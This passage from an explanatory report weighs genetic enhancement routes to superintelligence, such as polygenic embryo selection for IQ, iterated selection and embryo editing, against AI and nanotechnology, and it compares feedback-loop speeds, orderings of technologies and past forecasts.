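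The method assumes that families don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect intelligence. A high figure doesn't mean that intelligence is fixed. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

To find the variants involved, researchers compare the DNA of large numbers of people at millions of places where it commonly differs, and check whether each variant is associated with slightly higher or lower intelligence test scores. The largest studies use years of schooling instead, because far more people have reported it. In 2018, Lee and colleagues studied 1.1 million people and linked 1,271 variants to schooling. A typical variant was associated with an extra 1.7 weeks of schooling.

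A polygenic score adds up these tiny effects. Researchers rate a score by its R², the share of a trait's variation that the score predicts. Published scores for cognitive ability had not passed 10% when Herasight, an American company that screens embryos, reported 16.4% for its own. Herasight had tested its score against results from a short reasoning test in UK Biobank, a research database of half a million volunteers.

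Part of the gap between 16% and 66% comes from the test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Results from people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.61. Common variants explain about 22% of the differences on this test, which suggests at least 35% for the underlying ability. In 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues analysed whole genomes, including rarer variants, and their results point to 33–40%. Larger samples should bring scores closer to that level. Geneticists still disagree about what explains the rest of the twin estimate.

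Genetic scores for embryo selection should be judged by how well they predict differences between siblings, not by their accuracy in the general population, because parents choose among siblings. A variant that is more common in a prosperous region will correlate with higher test scores even if it has no effect on the brain. Parents' genes also affect the home they provide, which can influence their children's results even if the children don't inherit those genes. Siblings share a region and a home, so these influences cannot explain why one does better than another. Scott Alexander, in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, explains that some early studies confused such influences with the direct effects of genes, so companies need to check their genetic scores on siblings.

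The results of such checks vary. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* found that family-level influences are strongest for cognitive and educational traits, which scores otherwise predict best. About half of the predictive power came from differences between families. Researchers followed the twins in the study from age 7 to 26, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. Herasight's score lost less predictive power. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, its correlation with the reasoning test fell from 0.41 to 0.36, so about three-quarters of the explained variance remained. One likely reason is that Herasight left out schooling data because they predict differences between siblings less well.

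Scores also lose accuracy outside the population they come from. Most variants in a score do not affect the brain themselves, but people tend to inherit them along with others that do, and these patterns of inheritance differ between populations. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that a score works best in people like those in the original studies, who have mostly been of European ancestry. In a sample of American children, the effect of Herasight's score was 66% as large in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59% as large in East Asian Americans, although that group had only 136 children.

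### How much embryo selection could add

A couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and usually transfer one at a time. Clinics can already take a few cells from each embryo to look for serious disorders, so scoring the embryos for other traits adds little to the procedure. The expected gain in IQ from choosing the one with the highest score is

gain = i(n) × √(R²/2) × 15

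The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how far scores spread around the average. Across the population, a polygenic score's predictions have a standard deviation of √R² × 15 points. The formula halves R² because only about half of genetic variation is between siblings. The factor i(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n embryos exceeds the average one. For ten embryos, it is about 1.54.

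With an R² of 0.10, predicted IQs among sibling embryos have a standard deviation of 3.35 points, and the highest of ten is expected to be about 5 points above the embryos' average. The table gives the expected gain for other cases.

| Embryos | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.19 | R² = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 5.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
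| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the last column's figures for 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos. They assumed that predicted IQs among a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which means an R² of 0.50 in this formula. No existing score comes close to that. They still concluded in their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper*, that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations.

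Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to be the best so far. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, explains in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that after 100 embryos the next one has only about a 1% chance of being the best, and if it is, it will probably be only slightly better than the previous best. For the same reason, the number of embryos needed for a large gain depends heavily on the score's accuracy. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, cite calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation. By the formula, that number is about right if the score has an R² of 0.12, but a thousand embryos would be enough with an R² of 0.19.

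The R² in the formula has to hold between siblings. If half of a 10% score's accuracy comes from differences between families, the gain from ten embryos drops from 5.2 to 3.6 points. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos by combining the real genomes of couples, and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points for the best of ten with the scores of the time. They also tested selection for height in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them. Scores have improved since then, so the low estimate for IQ is out of date, but the height result still shows how unreliable a prediction about one child can be.

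The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Many IVF patients have about five embryos, and some embryos do not survive freezing, fail to implant or are miscarried. Gwern estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score available in 2016. Including the losses in two groups of real patients lowered the estimate to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. If the same proportions held for a score with an R² of 0.19, the gain for patients like these would be about 1 to 1.6 points. Younger women who used IVF only to select embryos would probably do better.

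### The companies and their critics

Two companies now offer parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. One of them, Nucleus Genomics, launched its service in June 2025. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, puts the price at about $6,000 on top of IVF and quotes the founder's pitch: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too."

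Nucleus estimates that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 7.2 IQ points over an average one, roughly half the 14 points in that headline. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the larger figure, 14.3 points, is the average difference Nucleus calculated between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The average embryo is the more useful comparison because parents without the test would be choosing more or less at random. When the company evaluated its score on siblings, the score explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability, which gives a gain of 7.1 points under the formula. Komando mentions an outside analysis that puts the gain nearer 5 points.

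In 2025, Herasight advertised a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports the company's estimate that five embryos are enough for six points. Herasight's sibling data support a gain of 5.6 points from five embryos after correcting for luck in a 13-question test, and 4.4 points without the correction. The correction is reasonable because genes affect ability, not luck on the day, but it assumes that a few minutes of verbal and numerical questions measure the same thing as a full IQ test. Herasight also keeps the details of its score secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

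When it entered the market, Herasight accused Nucleus of publishing misleading and unreliable predictions. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the evidence did not show Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal.

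The watchdog was right about individual embryos. Siblings' IQs typically vary around the family average with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a score were as good as the one Nucleus describes, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64% of the time. About one in four children chosen as the highest-scoring of ten embryos would still have a lower IQ than expected of an average embryo from the same parents.

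The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in December 2025, saying that polygenic screening lacks enough evidence of safety and effectiveness for clinics to offer it, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine. The 2026 review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists similar warnings from other professional bodies. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that the companies' promises have divided scientists. Fechtel (2026) raises a social objection in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, arguing that companies such as Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

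The claimed average gains are more believable than the slogans because they follow from tests on thousands of siblings and simple statistics. But nobody has measured these gains in children born from selected embryos. The first birth after polygenic screening was in 2020, and few of these children are old enough for a reliable intelligence test.

Parents may also prefer to select for health. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) found that discarding only high-risk embryos would do little, but choosing the lowest-risk one could cut the risk of some diseases by nearly half. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a generally critical post, summarises this and similar work. The embryo with the lowest risk of schizophrenia or diabetes will often not be the one with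 the highest predicted IQ. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, covers why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

### Iterated embryo selection

Breeders get much larger changes than one round of selection allows, because they select again in every generation, but a human generation takes 25 years or more. Iterated embryo selection would avoid the wait by keeping every generation except the last in the laboratory:

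1. Researchers collect cells from several donors and turn them into stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell.
2. They grow the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
3. They fertilise the eggs, score the resulting embryos and keep the best.
4. They take new stem cells from those embryos and repeat the process.
5. After several rounds, a woman carries one of the final embryos to term.

Each round combines useful variants from different donors, so the gains accumulate. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round would add up to 65 points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten. These are upper limits because the embryos become more alike as the useful variants spread, leaving less variation to select from. Shulman and Bostrom also assumed the same very good score as in the table's last column.

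A real score would lose accuracy with each round of making eggs and sperm. Many of the variants it uses are only markers that lie near the variants affecting the brain, and each round reshuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those variants. Researchers could correct for this only by finding the variants that affect the brain, or by testing people who had grown from such embryos.

Gwern roughly estimated that the procedure might take a year and cost between $1 million and $100 million, but that it was more than ten years away, perhaps several decades. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from other cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers made mouse eggs from skin cells, and about 3.5% of the resulting embryos became live pups. In 2024 another Japanese team grew large numbers of human cells that normally develop into eggs or sperm, but these had not yet gone through meiosis, the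 division that halves the number of chromosomes.

In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a different method, making 82 eggs by putting the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei had been removed. About 9% of those they fertilised developed for six days, the stage when clinics usually transfer embryos, but these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method might one day help infertile couples, but each artificial egg uses up a donated one, so it would not provide the large numbers of eggs that selection needs.

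Plentiful eggs would help the screening companies even with a single round of selection. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly calls laboratory-grown eggs a priority, since the number of embryos limits what selection can do. At present accuracy, choosing from 500 embryos instead of 10 would raise the gain from 7 points to about 14.

### Editing embryos

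Visscher and colleagues modelled what would happen if doctors could safely change a few variants linked to common diseases. Ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by five standard deviations. The effects are this large because a few variants give strong protection and almost nobody has them. For major depression, which lacks such variants, ten edits would reduce the risk only from 15% to 9%.

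Intelligence is probably more like depression, where each genetic variant has a small effect, than cholesterol, which some single variants can change substantially. In 2014, Rietveld and colleagues found that each copy of the variants they had linked to cognitive performance was associated with about 0.3 IQ points. An average person already has about one of the two possible copies of the better version of a common variant, so editing ten of these variants would add about 3 points. Raising IQ by 100 points would take more than 300 edits at that rate, and in practice many more, because the remaining variants have weaker effects.

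The model also assumes that editors know which variants to change. Today's association studies mostly identify a stretch of DNA, not the exact variant within it that has the effect. A polygenic score can still work with a misidentified variant because it needs only a correlation, but editing that variant would achieve nothing and might cause harm. Visscher and colleagues expect researchers to identify many of the right variants within decades, and think tens or hundreds of edits might be possible in about 30 years. Anomaly, whose company has a commercial interest in selection, also thinks editing many genes at once is years away.

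Experiments on human embryos suggest that gene editing is still far from reliable. In the first, in 2015, a team in Guangzhou tried to repair one gene in 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies. Of the 54 surviving embryos they tested, only four had the intended DNA. In 2017 a team in Oregon reported that 42 of 58 edited embryos were free of a mutation that causes heart disease, compared with about half expected without editing. Other scientists questioned whether the gene had really been repaired in all 42. In 2020 researchers in New York found that embryos failed to mend about half of the cuts made by the CRISPR editing tool, and many of those embryos then lost part or all of a chromosome.

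Newer tools can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which avoids much of this damage. But small risks add up over many edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, 37% of embryos would be unharmed after 100 edits, and 5% after 300. Researchers could avoid this by editing cells in a dish, checking them and making an embryo only from a cell without serious errors. The company eGenesis has used this approach to produce living pigs with 69 edits, cloned from edited cells, to provide organs for transplants. Those edits switched genes off or added new ones, so they show that a heavily edited mammal can live, but not that anyone knows how to improve a brain.

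Most variants also affect more than one trait, so a change that raises intelligence might have other effects. The evidence within the normal range is fairly reassuring. American children with higher Herasight scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and psychosis, and did not have more autistic traits, although earlier research had found that some of the same variants contribute to autism. But Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for an extreme change in one trait might not survive, and that no one can easily predict how new combinations of variants would affect development before birth.

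The law currently stops anyone in most rich countries from trying this openly. Since late 2015, the United States Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves heritable changes to embryos. British law forbids clinics to implant edited embryos, and China made implanting them a crime after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui went to prison. Polygenic screening is less restricted in the United States, where no federal law forbids parents to select embryos for intelligence.

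Investors are nevertheless interested in editing. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million, with backing from Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it wanted to prevent hereditary disease and would not work on a pregnancy until research had shown the method to be safe. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, has been more open about eventually wanting to offer enhancement.

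### Whether any of this reaches superintelligence

Selecting once from ten embryos clearly does not. If every child in a country gained 7 IQ points, though, the number scoring above 145 would rise more than fourfold, because a small shift in a bell curve has a large effect at its edge. But only about 2% of American babies come from IVF. If all of them gained 7 points, about 5,200 American children born each year would go on to score above 145, instead of 4,900.

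Iterated selection or extensive editing could do much more. If IQ follows the bell curve that far out, the world should have about 2,400 people with an IQ of 175 or higher. A programme that produced 10,000 more would increase their number fivefold, and they could work together from an early age. Cloning would be a cruder way to produce a similar group, and it needs no polygenic score. Gwern estimated that clones of the most gifted donors would average 3 to 4 standard deviations above the population, but cloning cannot produce people more gifted than the best donors.

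A superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best human minds, and ten thousand people at the level of today's most brilliant would each only match them. They would also think at the usual biological speed, so they would not count as Vinge's weak superhumanity either. Together they might qualify as a collective superintelligence if they far outperformed all of present science. That seems unlikely for a group about a thousandth the size of the world's research workforce, unless ten thousand brilliant people can solve problems that millions of ordinary researchers cannot.

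The case for superintelligence therefore depends on exceeding the range people have reached so far. If IQ follows a bell curve, the highest among 8 billion people would be about 195. The upper limit after ten rounds of selection, 230, does not correspond to any known level of ability, because IQ ranks people against one another and there is nobody to compare such a person with. The genetic scores used for selection also come from studies of people who were mostly within 30 points of the average. Adding up the small effects found in those studies might produce a new kind of mind, or it might produce a person who is very good at IQ tests but not much better than today's best at physics or politics.

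Selective breeding can push a trait far outside its original range. Scientists in Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896 and raised it from about 5% to about 20%. On the same feed, a 2005 breed of meat chicken weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed. These results are good evidence against the idea that the best living humans must be near a genetic limit. But fast-growing chickens also have weak legs and heart trouble. Breeders could see such problems in each generation and select against them, whereas iterated embryo selection has no births between rounds, so any harm would stay hidden until the first children grew up.

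The time children take to grow up also prevents a fast runaway. The laboratory could complete many rounds of selection within a few years, but the intelligence explosion that Good described needs the improved minds to take over the work of improvement, and they would be infants. The generation time of that loop, to use Ord's term, is at least 20 to 25 years, while a new leading AI model takes about three months to train. A child born in 2027 from an embryo selected this year would be ready to start a doctorate in about 2049. Some writers have proposed avoiding the delay by editing the brains of adults, but no one yet has a way to make hundreds of changes in billions of living neurons, and many of the variants probably act while the brain is forming.

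## Whether one technology would deliver the others, and in what order

Nobody has built an assembler, and genetically enhanced children would take decades to grow up. Nanotechnology or genetic engineering might still arrive sooner if another technology were developed first and used to solve its problems. In The Futurist, Kurzweil raised this possibility for AI and nanotechnology, asking whether "the chicken or the egg" would come first.

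Kurzweil considered whether strong AI, meaning machines that think better than people, would come before or after full nanotechnology, meaning assemblers. If AI came first, it could solve any remaining design problems for assemblers. If assemblers came first, they could build the computers that strong AI needs, while nanobots scanned human brains in enough detail for researchers to reproduce human thinking in software. Kurzweil expected each field to help the other, but he thought nanotechnology would arrive slightly earlier, with its main breakthroughs in about 2025 and strong AI in 2029.

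### What came first

By the end of 2025, nobody had built an assembler or a brain-scanning nanobot. AI had still become good enough to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, without either of the things Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to provide. Its hardware was made by lithography, and its software came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing and then rewarding them for correct answers. Neural networks use a simplified idea of the brain cell, but that idea dates from the 1940s.

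Kurzweil's prediction that nanotechnology would come first was about machines that can assemble other structures, and it was wrong. Modern chips are nanotechnology in the loose sense, but they don't make the prediction correct. Kurzweil already knew this about chips in 2006, and he wrote that they still lacked the essential ability to assemble other structures.

So AI can get at least this far without assemblers. The other half of his question, whether AI will now produce them, remains open.

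### The claim that superintelligence would quickly bring nanotechnology

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the first superintelligence would probably develop any technology we can foresee, and do so quickly. The first example he listed was mature molecular manufacturing, which would make very powerful computers and whole brain emulation possible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly claims that large numbers of AI systems doing research could compress decades of technological development into years or months.

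The best-known scenario is in Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). An AI that had learned to predict how proteins fold would design proteins that act as simple machines, get existing laboratories to make them, and use them to build better machines, eventually reaching full molecular nanotechnology. He imagined that this might take about a week. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week, so the physical steps would cause almost all of the delay. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, adds that the AI could use this nanotechnology to build nanocomputers, which would make it more capable still.

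AI has since largely solved the problem that this scenario starts with, predicting the shape a protein folds into. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and what it does depends on its shape. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted about two-thirds of the shapes roughly as accurately as laboratory measurements. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) lists protein structure first among its examples of AI's contributions to science. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

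Six years later, molecular nanotechnology has not followed, which suggests that folding was never the main obstacle. Knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to work out which protein would do a particular job, and protein machines are still far from Drexler's machines of ceramic and diamond. The lack of nanotechnology doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he imagined a superintelligence using the predictions, and AlphaFold only makes them.

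AlphaFold also needed laboratory work. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about half a century.

### What AI has designed, and what laboratories had to find out

Designing a new protein is the reverse of predicting a protein's shape, and AI has improved at it quickly. In 2023, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that 19% of the proteins it designed with the program RFdiffusion stuck to their targets, roughly a hundred times the success rate of earlier methods. In 2025, another group reported an average success rate of 46% with BindCraft.

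These are excellent results for a single part with a single job. If a machine needed ten such parts and each had a 46% chance of working, the first complete design would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of working. Engineers would test the parts separately and replace the bad ones, but they would have to wait for the laboratory results.

In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford also used AI to design about 300 whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They had to try growing the viruses to find out which genomes worked, and 16 of them produced working viruses.

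Robots can do some of this testing. In early 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 recipes for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40%. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that this kind of closed loop works best where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments, and that it helps much less with one-off observations or large facilities.

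An earlier robotic laboratory shows that automated experiments also need reliable interpretation. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had probably discovered no new materials, because the software had misidentified what it made. *AI Finds A Way*, a paper from August 2026, concludes more generally that today's headline successes depend on careful framing of the problem and strong checks, including experiments, to tell discoveries from artefacts.

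Google's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, is perhaps the best example of AI producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. In two days, it proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent about ten years reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it. But the team's earlier papers contained important clues, and its decade of experiments showed that the proposal was right. DeBardeleben notes that in the wider tests of Co-Scientist, human experts still chose which ideas to test in the laboratory.

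Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome analyzes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. Tools like this could help researchers find the exact variants to edit in embryos, but the tools don't predict how an edit would affect a person's mind. To predict that, researchers need DNA and cognitive test scores from large numbers of people, and computation can't replace that data.

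### How far thinking can replace experiment

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence would have to start from existing concepts and wait for experiments to finish, and that most of its hypotheses would be wrong. Running many experiments at once only partly solves this, because people often need the results of one to think of the next. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that physical tests are slow and partial, and that someone has to interpret them.

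DeBardeleben accepts the objection that a very capable AI would also be better at choosing experiments and judging their results, but points out that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". To show how fast research moves when it doesn't have to wait for laboratory measurements, he uses the problem of finding the largest network in which each point has only a few links and a short path joins any two. A computer can both propose and check these networks. A public table tracks the record for 126 versions of the problem, and by 7 October 2026 people had entered 192 new records that year, across 80 of the versions. DeBardeleben warns that the older history is incomplete and that the burst of records doesn't prove AI caused it.

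On the other side, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can check a hypothesis against far more past results than any person could, and so design a better next experiment. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground.

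Einstein shows how much a great mind can get out of existing data, but he did use the data. In 1913 he and a friend calculated that, under an early version of general relativity, Mercury's orbit would shift by 18 arcseconds a century. Astronomers had measured an unexplained shift of about 43. The final version, in 1915, gave the right number. Without the measurement, he would have had less reason to give up the early version and less reason to trust the later one.

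The two sides are closer than they seem, since most of the week in Yudkowsky's scenario goes to waiting for physical steps. They mainly disagree about how many rounds of experiment a project needs. Suppose human researchers would take 40 rounds of six weeks each, or about four and a half years. Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster, so each round still takes close to six weeks. But if better thinking gets the answer in five rounds, the project takes about seven months. Yudkowsky's one-week timeline requires almost everything to work the first time. Protein design is far from that reliable today, although success rates have risen quickly.

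Reasoning without experiments should achieve more in some fields than in others. Physicists have known the equations that govern chemistry since the 1920s, so a superintelligence could in principle calculate how a molecular machine would behave. But the computation needed for an exact answer grows extremely fast with the number of electrons, and approximations need checking against experiments. Nobody has equations for predicting a mind from a genome. A superintelligence might therefore design an assembler mostly by calculation, if assemblers are possible, but would find it much harder to design a more intelligent child.

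It is plausible that superintelligence would eventually develop any nanotechnology that physics allows, but there is little evidence that it would do so within days.

### How long each loop takes

Ord's generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, limits how fast any runaway can go. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it is about three months for AI software. New chip processes take years. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began mass production of its last three major processes in 2020, 2022 and 2025.

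*Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites a long-term average of 26 to 30 years between human generations. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration* gives roughly consistent figures, with typical ages at a child's birth of 24 for mothers and 28 for fathers. An enhanced child would need about as long to become a researcher.

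| What has to happen | Time per cycle | Cycles in 28 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a new leading AI model | About 3 months | 112 |
| Introduce a new chip process | 2 to 3 years | 9 to 14 |
| Raise a new generation of people | 26 to 30 years | 1 |

A slow loop can keep up with a faster one if each cycle brings a large enough gain. If each AI model were only 10% better at research than the last, 112 models would multiply research ability about 43,000 times, and one generation of enhanced people would have to match that to keep up.

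In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a participant replaced the machine in Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person". In this version, improving people is an intellectual activity, so such a person could produce even better people, and so on. Others thought the logic held up about as well as the original. One objected that no person, however clever, has time to master every field. The length of human childhood is a more serious problem, because ten generations would take about 280 years.

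Nanotechnology has no row in the table because nobody has built the machine that would carry out the loop. Drexler's assemblers would copy themselves quickly, but the copies would be no better than the originals. Assemblers could shorten the hardware loop by making new chips without new factories, but something else would have to design the chips.

A runaway is therefore most likely to start in AI software and be sustained by chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that the hardware loop could pay for itself. A chip that cost $2 an hour to run and did a knowledge worker's job might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and the owner could spend the difference on more chips.

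### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if people could choose the order, superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help them deal with the danger of nanotechnology in war or terrorism, while nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise overall risk.

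Suppose that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 28%.

This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years let researchers halve its risk to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first falls to 19%, slightly lower than with the other order. The argument for haste depends on how much safer people could make AI by waiting. Assemblers might also shorten the wait by providing cheap, powerful computers that would make superintelligence easier to build.

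In a later working paper on timing, described in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that the best delay is usually modest.

### Enhanced humans before superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to make people smarter first. They think that *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for people, is too hard for today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice their own mistakes well enough to solve it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the same supplement, adds that such people might be better at designing treaties and institutions to control AI.

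Tsvi Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to make the case for editing human embryos, according to Mother Jones (2026). Its funding proposal, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, states that the only hope is to delay human-level AI until people can solve alignment.

The most obvious objection is that enhancement is too slow. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge estimates 15 to 30 years to develop the technology and at least 20 more for the children to grow up, for a total of 40 to 50 years. An advocate's *FAQ* on the Effective Altruism Forum concedes that enhancement is almost useless if human-level AI arrives within 15 years, but argues that it is still worth speeding up. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AI arrives and destroys humanity, until enhanced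 people end the danger. Ending it after 40 years instead of 50 would lower the total risk by 5 percentage points, or by 1 point if the yearly chance were 10%.

The arithmetic is right, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the yearly chance rises. At 20% a year, the benefit is about a hundredth of a percentage point, because humanity would almost certainly not last 40 years. The calculation also rests on the assumption that enhanced people would succeed.

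Another objection is that enhanced people might speed AI up. Bostrom agreed, writing in The Conversation that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and so bring forward the day machines overtake us. He still favoured enhancement because he thought it better for more competent people to manage the transition, even if it came somewhat earlier.

Benson-Tilsen replies in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that smarter AI researchers would be more likely to understand the danger and stop. But in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies went on building more powerful systems. Benson-Tilsen could say that these leaders don't yet see the danger as concrete and near, but competition would push enhanced researchers to keep building too.

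He also asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. If it wouldn't, he argues, making them more intelligent probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one. But lowering intelligence might reduce the risk, since less intelligent people would presumably take longer to build superintelligence.

Millidge doubts that enhanced people would be safer than AI. Developers can copy an AI, pause it, return it to an earlier version and read at least some of its reasoning, none of which they can do with a person. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people already share basic social motives and that modest enhancement would not change them. But Millidge is discussing millions of people with IQs that might exceed 300, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a limited number of researchers somewhat beyond today's best, working in a well-designed institution.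 Millidge's worry applies much more strongly to the first group.

### Whether anyone can choose

Bostrom's preferred order is now emerging without anyone having to choose it. AI has advanced quickly, while mechanical assembly of molecules is still limited to a few reactions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their preferred order would require governments to stop frontier AI for decades. They write that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, because even brilliant researchers could not solve alignment in the middle of a race. Vinge's argument about competition applies to such a halt, since any country that kept developing AI could expect a large advantage.

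Even a successful halt might not keep the technologies in the intended order. Millidge points out that the neuroscience needed to monitor or correct enhanced minds could also let people copy a brain into software or write an AI that works on the same principles. Research meant to make humans safer and smarter could therefore produce machine intelligence first.

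## Forecasts and surveys of when, and by which route

People have been predicting dates for superintelligence for more than sixty years, so some of the predictions can now be checked. The table groups the best-known forecasts by route. The forecasters include Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The wording of the three oldest forecasts comes from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website. The date for brain emulation is Bostrom's, as summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

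| Route | Forecaster | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do by 1985 | Failed |
| AI | Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Failed |
| AI | Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010 | Failed |
| AI | Moravec, 1999 | Human-level robots by 2040 | Open |
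| Any of his four routes | Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| AI | Kurzweil, 2006 | Strong AI in 2029 | Open |
| AI merged with human minds | Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Brain emulation | Bostrom, 2014 | The necessary technologies by very roughly mid-century | Open |
| Nanotechnology | Kurzweil, 2006 | Main breakthroughs in about 2025 | Failed |
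| Nanotechnology | Kurzweil, 2006 | Nanobots expanding people's minds by about 2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
| Genetics | Kurzweil, 2006 | Full effects felt across society by 2020 | Failed |

The early AI forecasters were right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion. Good said only that his machine was "more probable than not", so one miss does not prove his estimate unreasonable. But the other forecasters also expected progress too soon.

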